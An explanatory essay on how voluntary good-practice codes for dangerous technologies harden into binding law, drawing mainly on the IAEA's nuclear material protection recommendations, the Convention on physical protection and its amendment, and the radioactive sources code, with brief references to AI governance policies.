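# Do Voluntary Good Practice Compendia for Dangerous Technologies Become Binding Rules?

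## What good practice codes are and how one can become binding

A good practice compendium, or code for short, is a written collection of recommended practices that is not legally binding by itself. It may be called a code of conduct, guidelines, recommendations or a framework, but the name makes no legal difference. Governments, international bodies and industries have written codes for radioactive sources, chemical plants, genetic engineering, power grids, pipelines and internet-connected devices. Since the late 2010s, they have also written many for artificial intelligence. Some codes later became law, others stayed voluntary for decades, and an unknown number were forgotten.

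Lawyers class codes as soft law, meaning norms that should guide conduct but cannot be enforced as law. Shelton (2008), in *Soft Law*, reports that the term has no accepted definition. She also considers it a misnomer, because she thinks a text is either binding or not, and that the diplomats who negotiate it know which. A state that promises in writing to follow a code makes a political commitment, which creates no legal duty, but if it breaks the promise, other governments may still recall an ambassador or cut off aid.

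### Who writes codes, and why they choose them

International organisations write many codes. Boyle's *Some reflections* names the International Atomic Energy Agency, the International Maritime Organization, the UN Environment Programme and the Food and Agriculture Organization among those that do. Most such bodies cannot bind their members, so a recommendation is often the strongest measure they can issue. National regulators, trade associations, standards bodies and mixed coalitions also write codes. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University, describes 634 AI soft law programmes published between 2001 and 2019. The public sector created 36% of them, and alliances of governments, companies and non-profits created another 21%, so most were not written by industry alone.

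Speed is the usual reason for preferring a code to a treaty or statute. Multilateral treaties typically take decades, as Guruparan (2021) points out in *Influence of soft law grows in international governance*, and many then need domestic ratification, which can mean a political fight that a code avoids. Drafters can also revise a code quickly, which suits technical detail and unsettled science. In *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, Pasqua calls soft law a "living laboratory" in which governments can try out a requirement before they legislate. A code can also address companies directly, whereas treaties rarely impose duties on anyone except states. Where governments disagree, a code may be the only text they can realistically agree on. Shelton adds that states may comply less with non-binding texts but tend to promise more in them, so the overall effect could be larger than that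 of a cautious treaty.

Governments also have less creditable reasons for using codes. A code lets a government look active while taking on very little obligation, which Shelton lists among the explanations for soft law's growth. Eliantonio, Korkea-aho and Mörth (2023), in *Introduction to Research Handbook on Soft Law*, also raise the democratic objection that officials who use soft law in place of legislation can bypass parliaments and the public. It is hard to tell the motives apart from outside, because a government in a hurry may publish much the same document as one that would rather do nothing.

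### Five routes to binding force

Hardening is the process by which a recommended practice becomes a legal duty. It can happen in at least five ways, which differ in who has to act and how much of the original text remains.

Negotiators can turn a voluntary code or declaration into a treaty. They reach much of the agreement they need while arguing over the voluntary text. Shelton observes that a non-binding declaration preceded nearly every recent global human rights convention. But this step is far from automatic. The UN's 1981 declaration against religious intolerance took twenty years to negotiate, and no treaty has followed it. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and normally binds a company only once the company's own government passes a law to implement it. International lawyers also recognise a slower route, custom, in which a norm becomes binding because states follow it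 in the belief that the law requires them to.

**A statute or regulation can copy or cite the code.** Legislators can copy the wording or use incorporation by reference, in which a law, treaty, contract or licence makes a code binding by citing it instead of restating it. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies operate, reported in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2012) that US agencies have done this in thousands of regulations. It lets agencies use existing standards and save public money, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference Handbook* (2023). Incorporated material "has the force and effect of law", in the words of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

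Making a code binding tends to cause two problems. The first is that codes mix requirements with advice, so somebody has to decide which sentences become compulsory. The US Administrative Conference urges agencies to specify this in the regulation itself. Sensible advice can become a harsh rule if it is enacted with the word "shall", which in a British statute creates an absolute obligation, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. A defendant cannot then plead that the act was difficult or even impossible. The second problem is that the law can fall behind the code. A US agency must cite one particular edition and cannot adopt future editions in advance. When a new edition appears, the old one remains law until the agency amends its regulation, often after a round of public comment. Some agencies cope by declining to penalise firms that follow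 a newer edition of equal or better quality. Even so, the binding version is much harder to update than the voluntary code.

Anyone who controls something that others want can make following a code a condition of getting it, as in a contract, grant or licence. The Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* gives the example of stem cell research, where the top journals publish only scientists who can show that they follow agreed standards. A journal can only refuse the paper, but a customer or funder with a signed agreement can go to court, and a licensing authority can close the business. This route is quick because no legislature has to vote on the code itself, but it affects only people who need the money or the permission.

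A code can remain a set of recommendations and still serve as evidence of due care, or of compliance with a broader law. The duty comes from a general law, such as the rule that people must take reasonable care not to injure others, and the code helps a court decide what reasonable care required. According to an analysis in Lawfare, courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. Following them offers less certain protection, because a whole industry can be careless. Marchant, writing about self-driving cars, argues that conformity with private standards should give a manufacturer a partial defense, and that failure to conform should partially support an injured person's claim.

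British safety law goes further. HSE publishes ordinary guidance, which firms may ignore if they meet the law by other means, and Approved Codes of Practice, which have special legal status. An approved code still contains only recommendations, and breaking one is not in itself an offence under the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. But if a prosecutor proves that a firm did not follow a relevant provision, the burden of proof shifts to the firm, which must show that it complied with the law "in some other way" or the court will find it at fault (HSE, 2024).

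Codes can become binding this way without any government deciding that they should. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force through American negligence law, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?* reports that courts are already using such frameworks to define the standard of care.

**A law can oblige a company to publish its own policy and keep to it.** The government sets the subject and the company writes the rules. Coglianese and Lazer (2001), in *Management-Based Regulation*, named the wider family of such laws and identified the shift of discretion over policy from the regulator to the firm as its distinctive feature. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, think this suits AI because developers know more than regulators, and the products are too varied and change too fast for fixed design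 rules. The drawback is that people disagree about what counts as good management. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) expected this ambiguity to draw regulators deep into a firm's operations.

For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, the relevant document is a company's frontier safety policy. It states publicly which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires large developers to write, publish and obey such a policy. A law like this makes having a policy mandatory but leaves how demanding it is largely up to the company.

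### One recommendation under each route

Suppose an international agency publishes a code on storing hazardous goods, and paragraph 12 reads: "Operators should keep a register of dangerous items." Nobody can enforce that line as it stands, and an operator who ignores it risks embarrassment at most. The wording and penalties below are invented, but they reflect how each route makes a code binding.

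| Route | How the line reads | Who enforces it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | "Each State Party shall require operators to keep a register of dangerous items." | Other member states, by diplomacy or before a tribunal if the treaty provides one | The state answers for breaking international law; the operator pays nothing unless national law says so |
| Statute or regulation | "An operator shall comply with paragraph 12 of the Code, 2026 edition." | An inspectorate and the courts | A fine or prosecution, whether or not anyone comes to harm |
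| Contract, grant or licence | "The recipient will keep the register described in paragraph 12." | The customer, funder or licensing authority | Damages, repayment of the grant, or loss of the licence |
| Evidence | Paragraph 12 still says "should"; the statute says "take reasonable care" | An injured person or a prosecutor | Nothing by itself; in a lawsuit or prosecution, the missing register counts against the operator |
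| Own policy | "An operator shall publish a policy on dangerous items and comply with it." | A regulator, who compares the operator's conduct with its policy | A penalty if the policy promised a register; nothing if it did not |

Under the regulation, an inspector could fine a warehouse company in its first year without a register, even if nothing had gone wrong. Where the code serves only as evidence, the same company may go ten years without paying anything, until a fire injures a firefighter whose lawyer asks for the list of what was inside. Under the last route, the outcome depends on what the company chose to write. The routes can also combine. For example, a treaty provision usually needs a statute to implement it before it affects any warehouse.

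### How to judge what a code achieved

Four questions help to sort the cases. The first, and the easiest to answer, is what share of states or companies say they will follow the code (uptake). The second is whether all or part of the text became binding by any of the five routes, and how much was lost in the process (incorporation into law). The third is whether states and companies acted differently than they would have without the code (conduct). The fourth is whether the rule or regulator was steered towards the interests of the parties it is meant to restrain, and away from the public's (capture). A code can do well on one question and badly on another. Uptake may be nearly universal only because the text asks for little, and an industry may welcome incorporation because it wrote the text.

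Sponsors like to publish how many organizations have taken up a code, but uptake is a poor guide to conduct. Shelton cites the Global Reporting Initiative, a voluntary scheme for companies' environmental reporting. By March 2004, 416 companies had published reports that used its guidelines at least in part. Only 18 of them, about 4%, declared themselves fully in accordance with the guidelines, based on their own assessment.

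Even real compliance does not show that a code changed conduct, since the firms and states that follow it may be the ones that found it easy. A study of 107 countries, which Shelton also cites, found that those implementing the Basel Accord, a non-binding agreement on how much capital banks should hold, were richer, more democratic and less corrupt than the rest. Such countries might well have had sounder banks anyway. Crediting the code requires some evidence of what would have happened without it, and few codes have this. Such evidence could come from comparing conduct before and after the code, or from a similar group that the code did not cover.

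A separate problem is that codes that became statutes are easier to study, because they attract historians and leave behind records such as hearings and court judgments, while a code that nobody followed leaves only a document on an old website. Suppose governments write a hundred codes and ten become law. If researchers study all ten but only five of the other ninety, two-thirds of the codes they study will have become law, although the true share is one in ten. Codes that failed just before a disaster also attract study, which can bias the sample in the opposite direction. The cases that go unstudied probably include some codes that succeeded without attracting attention.

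The list of 634 AI programmes is an attempt to count every code, including those that never became famous. Only about 30% of the programmes publicly mention any mechanism for enforcement or implementation, which is a lower share than a handful of celebrated examples would suggest. That figure covers only what the texts contain, so it leaves open what happened to the programmes afterwards. No similar census covers nuclear security, chemicals or pipelines, so the older cases are much better evidence of how a code becomes binding than of how often this happens.

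Four views of what codes do compete to explain those cases:

- Codes are first drafts of law: governments use them to work out the content of a rule before anyone has to obey it, and legislators later adopt the result.
- Codes work without law: reputation, professional habit, demanding customers and the threat of regulation (the credible prospect that government will legislate if voluntary practice falls short) change conduct while the text stays voluntary.
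- Codes delay law: a voluntary code lowers the demand for legislation and so postpones or replaces it, an effect known as displacement.
- Disasters produce law: binding rules follow accidents and scandals, and an existing code supplies at most the wording.

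## The case that codes are first drafts of law

The best-known version of the first-draft view comes from the lawyer Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal. In *Pathways to international cooperation* (2009), they argue that states occasionally move straight to close cooperation but usually get there through "way stations", such as non-binding declarations, vague undertakings and agreements among a few countries.

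The reason they give is that a government may not know how serious a problem is, what other countries can deliver, or how people at home will react. A code lets it commit only as far as it is comfortable and learn the rest from experience. Experts who work with a code for some years also settle on terms and thresholds that treaty negotiators can adopt instead of starting from scratch.

Abbott and Snidal treat hardness as a matter of degree. They measure it on three scales, as Shaffer and Pollack (2010) explain in *Hard vs. Soft Law*: obligation (whether the text binds), precision (how exactly it states what to do) and delegation (whether a court or other third party interprets and enforces it). A text can move up one scale while moving down another. Both a detailed manual that binds nobody and a vague treaty that binds everyone are soft.

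Neither author thinks that every code will become law. They wrote in a 2000 article that soft law is sometimes a way station but that "often it is preferable on its own terms". The claim to test is therefore that where binding law does arrive, the earlier code contributed much to it by supplying content and making agreement easier.

### Guarding nuclear material

Nuclear security offers the best evidence for this claim. In June 1972 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) issued a booklet of recommendations on protecting nuclear material in use, storage and transit from theft. A revised version followed in 1975 as INFCIRC/225, its number in the agency's series of information circulars. IAEA's *The Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* dates the next four revisions to 1977, 1989, 1993 and 1999, and a fifth came out in 2011. No edition is binding by itself.

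The recommendations centre on a table that sorts nuclear material into three categories by how dangerous it would be in the wrong hands. Watanabe explains in *Multilateral conventions* that the hazard depends on the material's type, physical and chemical form, radiation level and quantity. Everton, Bayer and Carlson (2010) write in *Developments in The IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document* that Category I, which requires the strongest protection, includes more than 2 kg of unirradiated plutonium or more than 5 kg of unirradiated highly enriched uranium. Category III covers similar materials in gram or kilogram quantities. All three worked at Australia's nuclear safeguards office, which regulates security at home and administers the country's nuclear trade agreements.

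Since 1977, the table has also let a state move material down one category if the material emits more than 100 rads an hour, a dose rate at which a few hours' exposure can kill. The reasoning is that a thief who handled such material would soon be too ill to get away, so it needs less protection. For example, 3 kg of fresh plutonium belongs in Category I but could drop to Category II in an intensely radioactive mixture. The 2011 edition kept this rule but added that a state should think carefully before applying it if its threat assessment includes attackers who are "willing to die to accomplish their mission".

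This table is the kind of material the first-draft view describes. Any treaty on guarding nuclear material would need one like it, and the IAEA already had it by 1977. Without it, a diplomatic conference could spend a long time negotiating the technical thresholds.

### How suppliers made the recommendations binding

The recommendations in INFCIRC/225 acquired legal force without a multilateral treaty. A country that has reactors but no uranium must buy fuel abroad, and the seller can set terms. Everton and colleagues report that all of Australia's uranium supply agreements require each party to apply INFCIRC/225 to the material covered. American and Canadian agreements contain similar provisions. States receiving IAEA assistance must also agree to apply the recommendations, as ElBaradei, Nwogugu and Rames, three of the agency's officials, note in their survey *International law and nuclear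 energy*.

Some suppliers also check. An arrangement between the United States and India on reprocessing nuclear fuel lets visiting officials see the perimeter, access points and central alarm station. *IAEA Nuclear Security Recommendations (INFCIRC/225)* reports that the United States also carries out on-site security reviews in connection with its exports of nuclear material.

An exporter that set strict conditions alone might have lost customers to a less demanding rival, so in the 1970s the main nuclear exporters drew up common guidelines, which include physical protection among the conditions of supply. According to ElBaradei and colleagues, the guidelines were partly meant to stop sellers from competing for contracts by offering laxer non-proliferation terms.

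This success made the code harder to revise than a voluntary text is supposed to be, because so many agreements between states depended on it. When experts began work on the fifth revision in 2007, the IAEA was reorganising its security guidance into layers, with short recommendations near the top and practical detail in separate guides below. Fitting INFCIRC/225 into that scheme would have meant cutting much of its detail. But trade agreements by then relied on dozens of pages of that guidance for their legal obligations, and cutting it would have reduced those obligations. Amending the agreements to cite other guides would have been slow, and the guides might have been too prescriptive for the purpose, so the drafters kept the detail. Everton and colleagues, one of whom took part in the revision, call the result a compromise and doubt that it can last.

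### What the Convention took and what it left out

The treaty developed separately. In 1975 the first conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised the importance of protecting nuclear material and raised the possibility of a convention. States then negotiated the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material under the IAEA and adopted it in October 1979. It entered into force in February 1987, fifteen years after the first booklet.

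Everton and colleagues report that the Convention incorporates many elements of the 1977 edition of the recommendations, including the table of categories. A party must protect nuclear material at the agreed level during international transport while it is on the party's territory or aboard its ships or aircraft. It may not export or import nuclear material without assurances that the shipment will have that protection. The Convention also added duties that no recommendation could impose. Parties must treat theft, robbery and similar acts involving nuclear material as serious crimes, and must either prosecute suspects or extradite them. These criminal provisions apply even when the material never leaves the country.

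In other respects the Convention was much narrower than the code. The code had always covered domestic use and storage, where most nuclear material is kept most of the time, but the Convention's protection duties reached little beyond international transport. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, attributes this to the negotiating states' view that guarding material at home was a domestic matter. The Convention was also less detailed. It concentrated on what to protect and largely left how to protect it to INFCIRC/225. On Abbott and Snidal's scales, the Convention ranks higher than the code on obligation but lower on precision.

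| | Recommendations, 1977 edition | Convention of 1979 | Convention as amended in 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| International transport | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Domestic use, storage and transport | Covered | Criminal offences only, with few exceptions | Covered |
| Sabotage of nuclear facilities | Covered | No duty to protect facilities | Covered |
| Military material | Covered | Excluded | Excluded |
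| How to protect | Detailed advice | Broad levels for each category | Those levels plus twelve general principles |
| Binding? | Only where an agreement requires it | Yes, since 1987 | Yes, since 2016, on states that accept the amendment |

Delegation also stayed low, as the Convention provides for no inspections. Its text, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), also lets a party withhold information that would jeopardise its security or the protection of its material. Parties may opt out of sending disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, and China, France, Russia and many others have done so. An importer whose contract with Australia cites INFCIRC/225 has therefore accepted a stricter duty, at least for Australian uranium, than the original Convention imposed on anyone.

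### The amendment and its slow arrival

The recommendations continued to develop and shaped the treaty a second time. The fourth revision, in 1999, separated protection against theft from protection against sabotage and introduced the design basis threat, a description of the attackers a facility must be able to withstand. Around then, Australia and some other parties began pressing the IAEA to consider whether the Convention also needed revising. An expert group compiled twelve "fundamental principles" from the 1999 revision, and the IAEA's board adopted them in September 2001. Drafting of an amendment began that December, and states adopted it in July 2005 with the twelve principles in the text. The Government of Canada's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2016) shows that the Convention's title was also extended to include "and Nuclear Facilities".

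The attacks of September 11, 2001 did not produce the principles or the proposal for the amendment, though they could well have persuaded reluctant states to support it. NTI traces the amendment to fears of large-scale terrorism after the attacks, but according to the Australian account, the expert group had already reported "a clear need to strengthen the international physical protection regime" in May 2001. Australia was among the governments that had asked for the review, so its officials may be inclined to stress the earlier work, but they cite dated IAEA documents for it.

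Ratifying the amendment proved harder than adopting it. Two-thirds of the parties had to ratify, and by May 2010 only 36 of 143 had done so. Four nuclear security summits between 2010 and 2016 put pressure on governments to ratify. The 2012 summit in Seoul aimed for entry into force by 2014, but the amendment did not take effect until 8 May 2016, 44 years after the IAEA first recommended how to guard nuclear material inside a country. According to World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force*, 50 parties to the original Convention still had not accepted the amendment when it took effect.

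By then the binding text was partly out of date, because it reflected the 1999 edition, which the IAEA had replaced in 2011. The newer recommendations were the first to cover cyberattacks on security systems, and they gave much more attention to insiders and to exercises with mock attackers. The IAEA is now revising them again, according to its *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025). The treaty has changed once in the time the code has been revised four times.

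Ratification also does not ensure implementation in national law. Parties to the amended Convention must send the IAEA the laws and regulations that put it into effect. NTI's *Strengthen Legal Frameworks to Support Nuclear Security Globally* (2023) reports that, seven years after this duty became binding, 73 of the 131 parties had taken this simple step and 58, or 44%, had not. The number that had filed had doubled since the end of 2019, so states are catching up, and a country that has filed nothing may still have adequate laws. At least six more states have joined since that count, among them South Africa in 2024 and Mongolia in 2025.

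Some governments evidently regard the Convention as insufficient. More than 30 states have made a political commitment, which any other state can join, to "meet the intent" of the IAEA's recommendations and to invite periodic reviews by foreign experts. According to Bunn and colleagues, they include most of the countries with nuclear power plants, highly enriched uranium or plutonium. These states would have had little reason to make such a promise if the Convention had included the recommendations.

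### Transport rules, shipping and chemicals

Other codes became binding faster and with less loss. In 1961 the IAEA first published regulations for the safe transport of radioactive material by any means. These were only recommendations, except in operations that the agency assisted. ElBaradei and colleagues report that the international bodies with authority over particular kinds of transport have since widely adopted them as binding requirements. The IAEA remained responsible for the technical text. Carriers had good reason to go along, since they could not use a package that met the standard at the port of departure but failed a different one on arrival.

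The maritime code for irradiated nuclear fuel became binding even more easily. In 1993 the IAEA, the International Maritime Organization and the UN Environment Programme drafted voluntary safety rules for ships that carry used fuel, plutonium and high-level waste in heavy shielded containers called flasks. In 1999 governments amended the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea to make the code compulsory from 1 January 2001. The process took under eight years, largely because the treaty already existed. Amendments to its technical chapters take effect on a set date unless enough governments object, so the change did not have to wait for votes in national parliaments.

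Voluntary rules on trade in hazardous chemicals served as a working trial for a later treaty. In the 1980s, many countries that had banned a pesticide at home still exported it, often to places that could not assess the risk. In 1989, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the UN Environment Programme added a procedure called prior informed consent to their voluntary codes on pesticides and chemicals. When countries had banned or severely restricted a chemical for health or environmental reasons, the two organisations could list it and send other governments a summary of the evidence. Each government then decided whether to accept imports, and exporting countries were supposed to respect its decision. States turned the procedure into the Rotterdam Convention in 1998, and followed the new version voluntarily until the treaty entered into force in 2004, so the system operated without a break.

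In this case, states made the voluntary rules binding and kept most of their content, but the rules became harder to change. Adding a chemical to the Rotterdam Convention's list requires consensus among the parties, and since 2006 a few countries have repeatedly used this requirement to block the listing of chrysotile, the most widely used form of asbestos.

The clearest evidence that governments sometimes treat a non-binding code as a first draft of law comes from radioactive waste. In 1993 the IAEA's member states asked that preparations for a convention on waste safety begin only once work on a non-binding statement of principles had led to "broad international agreement". The agency's board approved the principles in March 1995, and states adopted the convention in 1997.

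### Did the codes cause the law?

A treaty may resemble an earlier code because it grew out of the code, or because both came from the same worry in the same governments. The nuclear case supports the first explanation for the treaty's content, since the table of categories and the twelve principles passed into it from the recommendations, and a committee had compiled the principles for that purpose. The case is much weaker evidence that the recommendations led states to want a treaty. States were already discussing a convention in 1975, only three years after the booklet appeared and the same year it was first revised. They had little time to learn from experience, which suggests they would have wanted a treaty anyway. Without the recommendations, they would probably have taken longer to negotiate it or settled for something vaguer.

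A code's quality is not enough to make it binding. In 1978 the IAEA issued five codes of practice for the safety of nuclear power plants, and later supplemented them with more than 60 guides. The codes had the same sponsor as the security recommendations, dealt with a hazard at least as well known, and were widely used by national regulators. Yet in 1995 ElBaradei and colleagues wrote that the international community was "not yet willing to transform these recommendations into binding standards". The Convention on Nuclear Safety, opened for signature the year before, obliges states to regulate their plants and report on it, but does not make the codes compulsory. The IAEA's later code on radioactive sources has also stayed voluntary. If a wait of 44 years counts as a success for the first-draft view, it is hard to say what would count as a failure, since a defender can reply that these codes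 will become binding later.

Shaffer and Pollack attribute the difference to how far powerful states agree. They argue that soft law develops smoothly into hard law mainly when those states agree and have little conflict over who gains and who loses. When the states disagree, they use codes and treaties against each other, and each promotes rules in whichever forum suits it. Their example is genetically modified food, where the United States and the European Union have each used international rules to counter the other's. A new code in such a dispute may be an attempt to undermine an existing law, and experience with it will not bring the parties closer to a treaty.

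Nuclear exporters had no such disagreement. None of them wanted stolen plutonium in circulation, and their customers bore much of the cost of extra guards. Exporters could also refuse to deliver. This leverage explains much of what the first-draft view would credit to the code, particularly the bilateral agreements, which made the full recommendations binding without waiting for a global agreement. The code still mattered, because two governments can cite a respected international document in one sentence of their agreement, and a buyer will accept it more readily than a standard the seller wrote. But a customer that applied INFCIRC/225 to imported uranium may have done so because it needed the uranium.

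The transport regulations, the shipping code, the chemicals procedure and the original nuclear Convention all deal mainly with things that cross borders, which also fits this explanation. At a border, another government has both a reason to care about the rule and a chance to turn the cargo away. Foreign governments also have a reason to care how a country guards a storeroom deep inside its territory, since stolen plutonium can travel, but they have much less chance to insist on a rule. For material that no foreign supplier controlled, there was no general treaty on domestic protection until 2016, and that treaty adopted the principles of the existing recommendations but left the detail voluntary.

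## The case that codes can change conduct without becoming law

Governments routinely declare the agreements they negotiate unenforceable, even on matters they care about a great deal, while two large firms that had bargained for months over an important deal would rarely do so. In *International Soft Law*, the law professors Guzman and Meyer (2010) set out to explain why governments do this, and much of their answer implies that a code can be worth having even if it never becomes binding.

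Voluntary codes work most easily when participants have little reason to break them. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, a non-binding agreement with 27 members, sets common procedures for inspecting ships' compliance with safety and pollution conventions. Once each member expects the others to follow these procedures, it has little to gain from using different ones, and a treaty would add mostly paperwork.

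Guzman and Meyer describe three pressures that can keep a state to its word without a court, even when it could gain by breaking it. Other states may stop complying too (reciprocity), punish the offender even though doing so also hurts them (retaliation), or trust its later promises less (reputation). Their example of reciprocity is a 1909 treaty on the waters along the US-Canada border, which has lasted because each side knows that if it stopped complying, the other would too. Reciprocity can also work without a legal duty. The United States signed SALT II, an arms control treaty with the Soviet Union, in 1979 but never ratified it. The Reagan administration said it had no legal obligation to comply but would keep to the treaty's limits as long as the Soviet Union did, and for several years both sides complied.

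Reciprocity works less well outside such two-sided bargains. If one government violates a human rights agreement, others will not start mistreating their own citizens in response, and the offender would hardly care if they did. In a large environmental agreement, nobody believes every member will quit because one small country cheated.

These pressures are stronger under treaties, so they do not explain why a state would choose a code. Guzman and Meyer explain the choice by arguing that international penalties destroy value. A firm that breaks a contract pays damages to its partner, but when a state breaks a commitment and loses its reputation, the state it wronged receives nothing. A treaty deters more breaches than a code, but each breach that still happens destroys more value.

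The trade-off can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose states break a code 20% of the time and a treaty 10% of the time, each breach does 10 units of harm, and the penalty adds 2 units of harm under the code and 20 under the treaty. The expected loss is 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 under the code and 0.1 × 30 = 3 under the treaty, so the code is better. If a breach does 50 units of harm, the losses become 10.4 and 7, and the treaty is better. On this reasoning, the case for binding rules grows with the danger, which weakens the case for relying on codes for very dangerous technologies.

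The legal scholar Kal Raustiala (2005) offers a reason for Shelton's observation that states promise more in non-binding texts. A non-binding text gives a state's partners less assurance, so they can ask it for stronger commitments in exchange. Guzman and Meyer cite Raustiala and agree with him on this point, but they still think a code affects behaviour less than a treaty with the same content. Any advantage of a code therefore depends on its content being stronger.

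It also depends on somebody noticing when a state falls short. Guzman and Meyer warn that reputation deters too little when outsiders cannot observe what the parties do, which is a serious problem for a code about locked cabinets in hospitals.

### The code on radioactive sources

A radioactive source is radioactive material sealed in a capsule or closely bonded in solid form. Hospitals use sources to treat cancer, and industry uses them to inspect metal and measure the contents of tanks and pipes. Hundreds of thousands exist, and a terrorist could combine one with explosives to make a "dirty bomb". The Convention on nuclear material does not cover most of them, because they contain no plutonium or uranium.

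In September 1999 the IAEA's board asked for exploratory talks on an "international undertaking" about such sources. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear, Radiation and Transport Safety* (2003), statements by board members suggested that a code would be the form most governments could accept. Experts met in March and July 2000 and had a text by the end of the second meeting. That September the board "took note" of the text, which did not commit any government to follow it.

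Some governments wanted more than a voluntary code. In April 2001 an African workshop on radiation law, held in Addis Ababa, called on the IAEA to create a forum that would give the code "a legally binding effect". The agency instead planned to ask states how they were implementing the voluntary text. Its board approved that plan on 10 September 2001, one day before the attacks on New York and Washington. The review was therefore already planned, but in August 2002 experts responded to the attacks by strengthening the code's security provisions. After two more meetings, the last with representatives of 21 states, the board approved a revised code on 8 September 2003.

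The code sorts radioactive sources into categories by the harm they could do to an unprotected person. The categories are based on the D-value, the amount of radioactivity at which an uncontrolled source could cause severe injury. Category 3 begins at the D-value, Category 2 at ten times that amount and Category 1 at a thousand times. The table gives the thresholds for caesium-137 in terabecquerels (TBq), each equal to a trillion decays a second.

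| Category | Danger without shielding or control | Typical uses | Caesium-137 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permanent injury after a few minutes' contact; probably fatal within an hour at close range | Large radiotherapy machines, irradiators | 100 TBq |
| 2 | Permanent injury after minutes to hours; possibly fatal after hours to days | Industrial radiography, some implanted cancer treatments | 1 TBq |
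| 3 | Permanent injury after some hours; death possible but unlikely after days to weeks | Fixed industrial gauges, instruments lowered into wells | 0.1 TBq |

The IAEA's *Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources* (2004) recommends that every state have a regulator that is independent of the users of sources and carries out announced and unannounced inspections. Each state should also keep a national register of at least its Category 1 and 2 sources. Before allowing such a source to be exported, the state should make sure, as far as practicable, that the buyer has a permit and that the importing country can manage the source safely.

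Raustiala's argument fits this case well. The binding convention on radioactive waste that states adopted in 1997 covers sealed sources only once they are out of use, while the later code covers them from manufacture to disposal. But nobody tried to negotiate a treaty with the same content as the code, so it is only a guess that states would have refused one.

Although the code has no legal force, the experts kept some duties narrow. They limited the trade rules to Categories 1 and 2, and states need only register sources in those categories. A caesium gauge of 0.5 TBq has five times the D-value, but a state can leave it off the register and still follow the code. Cupitt (2020), in *Mapping National Legal Frameworks for Radiological Security*, cites an estimate by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, that a dirty bomb made with a Category 3 source in New York would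 kill nobody at once, but the evacuation would cause about 800 deaths and the total cost would reach $24 billion.

### What a letter of support commits a state to

States could make a political commitment to the revised code. In 2003 the experts discussed several wordings for it. In one, a state would declare that it "will fully implement" the code, and a second sentence would make clear that this created no legal obligations. The IAEA's General Conference chose a weaker wording, urging each state to write to the Director General that it supports the agency's efforts and "is working towards following the guidance".

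A government with no regulator, no register and no inspectors can honestly write that letter. Many governments have written one. The IAEA reported 137 commitments at a review meeting in May 2019. Its web page for the *Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources*, with a country list updated on 26 August 2025, gives a total of 153, nearly four-fifths of the number of UN members. States were slower to accept the separate guidance on imports and exports, which the agency first issued in 2004. Only 114 had committed to it by 2018, although almost every country trades in radioactive goods.

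In Raustiala's bargain, states make an agreement non-binding so that its terms can be stronger. Here they softened the commitment twice, since the text is voluntary and the letter promises only to work towards following it. Near-universal uptake is therefore about what one would expect, whether or not the code changes conduct.

### Uptake set against national law

The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, tried to find out what governments had done. It drew 11 security elements from the code:

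- a national regulator
- offences or violations
- prohibitions
- fines or imprisonment
- licensing
- inspections
- a national register of sources or licences
- a list of controlled sources
- training for those who handle or oversee sources
- efforts to raise their awareness
- efforts to raise the public's awareness

Stimson Center researchers then searched for every national law or regulation that explicitly required radioactive sources to be secured, and compared each one with the list. They found 248 in 104 countries, so nearly half of the UN's 193 members had none. These laws usually set up a regulator, licences and inspections, but most lacked a register, criminal penalties or even a list of the sources they covered.

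Those figures come from a December 2018 paper. Four months later, the Stimson Center's *Radiological Source Security by UN Member States* (2019) described a database of 237 measures for 145 countries, and the researchers found none for the other 48. The share of states without a measure had fallen from nearly half to a quarter, although the total number of measures was slightly lower. It is very unlikely that 41 countries legislated in four months. The researchers probably searched better or counted differently, so the "nearly half" figure seems too high and the results seem sensitive to method. Cupitt, who directed the project, describes his later analysis of the data as exploratory.

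Stimson Center researchers also report that states which adhere to the code have significantly stronger legal frameworks. The code may have caused this, but there are at least three other possible explanations. A state that already has a good law can sign the letter without further work. Rich countries with capable civil services may be better at both passing laws and responding to IAEA requests. Some of the adhering states also had to legislate regardless of the code, because a European Union directive of December 2003 required member states to control high-activity sealed sources.

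Checking whether the laws tended to come after the letters would help separate these explanations. The association alone cannot separate them, but it counts against the most cynical view, that the letters have nothing to do with what governments do.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative applied stricter tests and found worse results. NTI (2020) assessed 175 countries and Taiwan as a baseline. NTI (2023) reported that 147 countries had a regulator for radioactive sources, but only 76 had enacted and implemented a basic legal requirement to protect the sources from theft, and 49 maintained a national register to track them. Progress since 2020 had been minimal.

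The figure for registers is the most useful of these, because the code explicitly recommends a register and a ministry can set one up without buying expensive equipment. Even if all 49 countries with a register support the code, more than 100 of its 153 supporters lack one, unless many have created registers since 2023. Some may keep a simpler list that did not meet NTI's test, but the gap is still large for a recommendation that has been in place for two decades.

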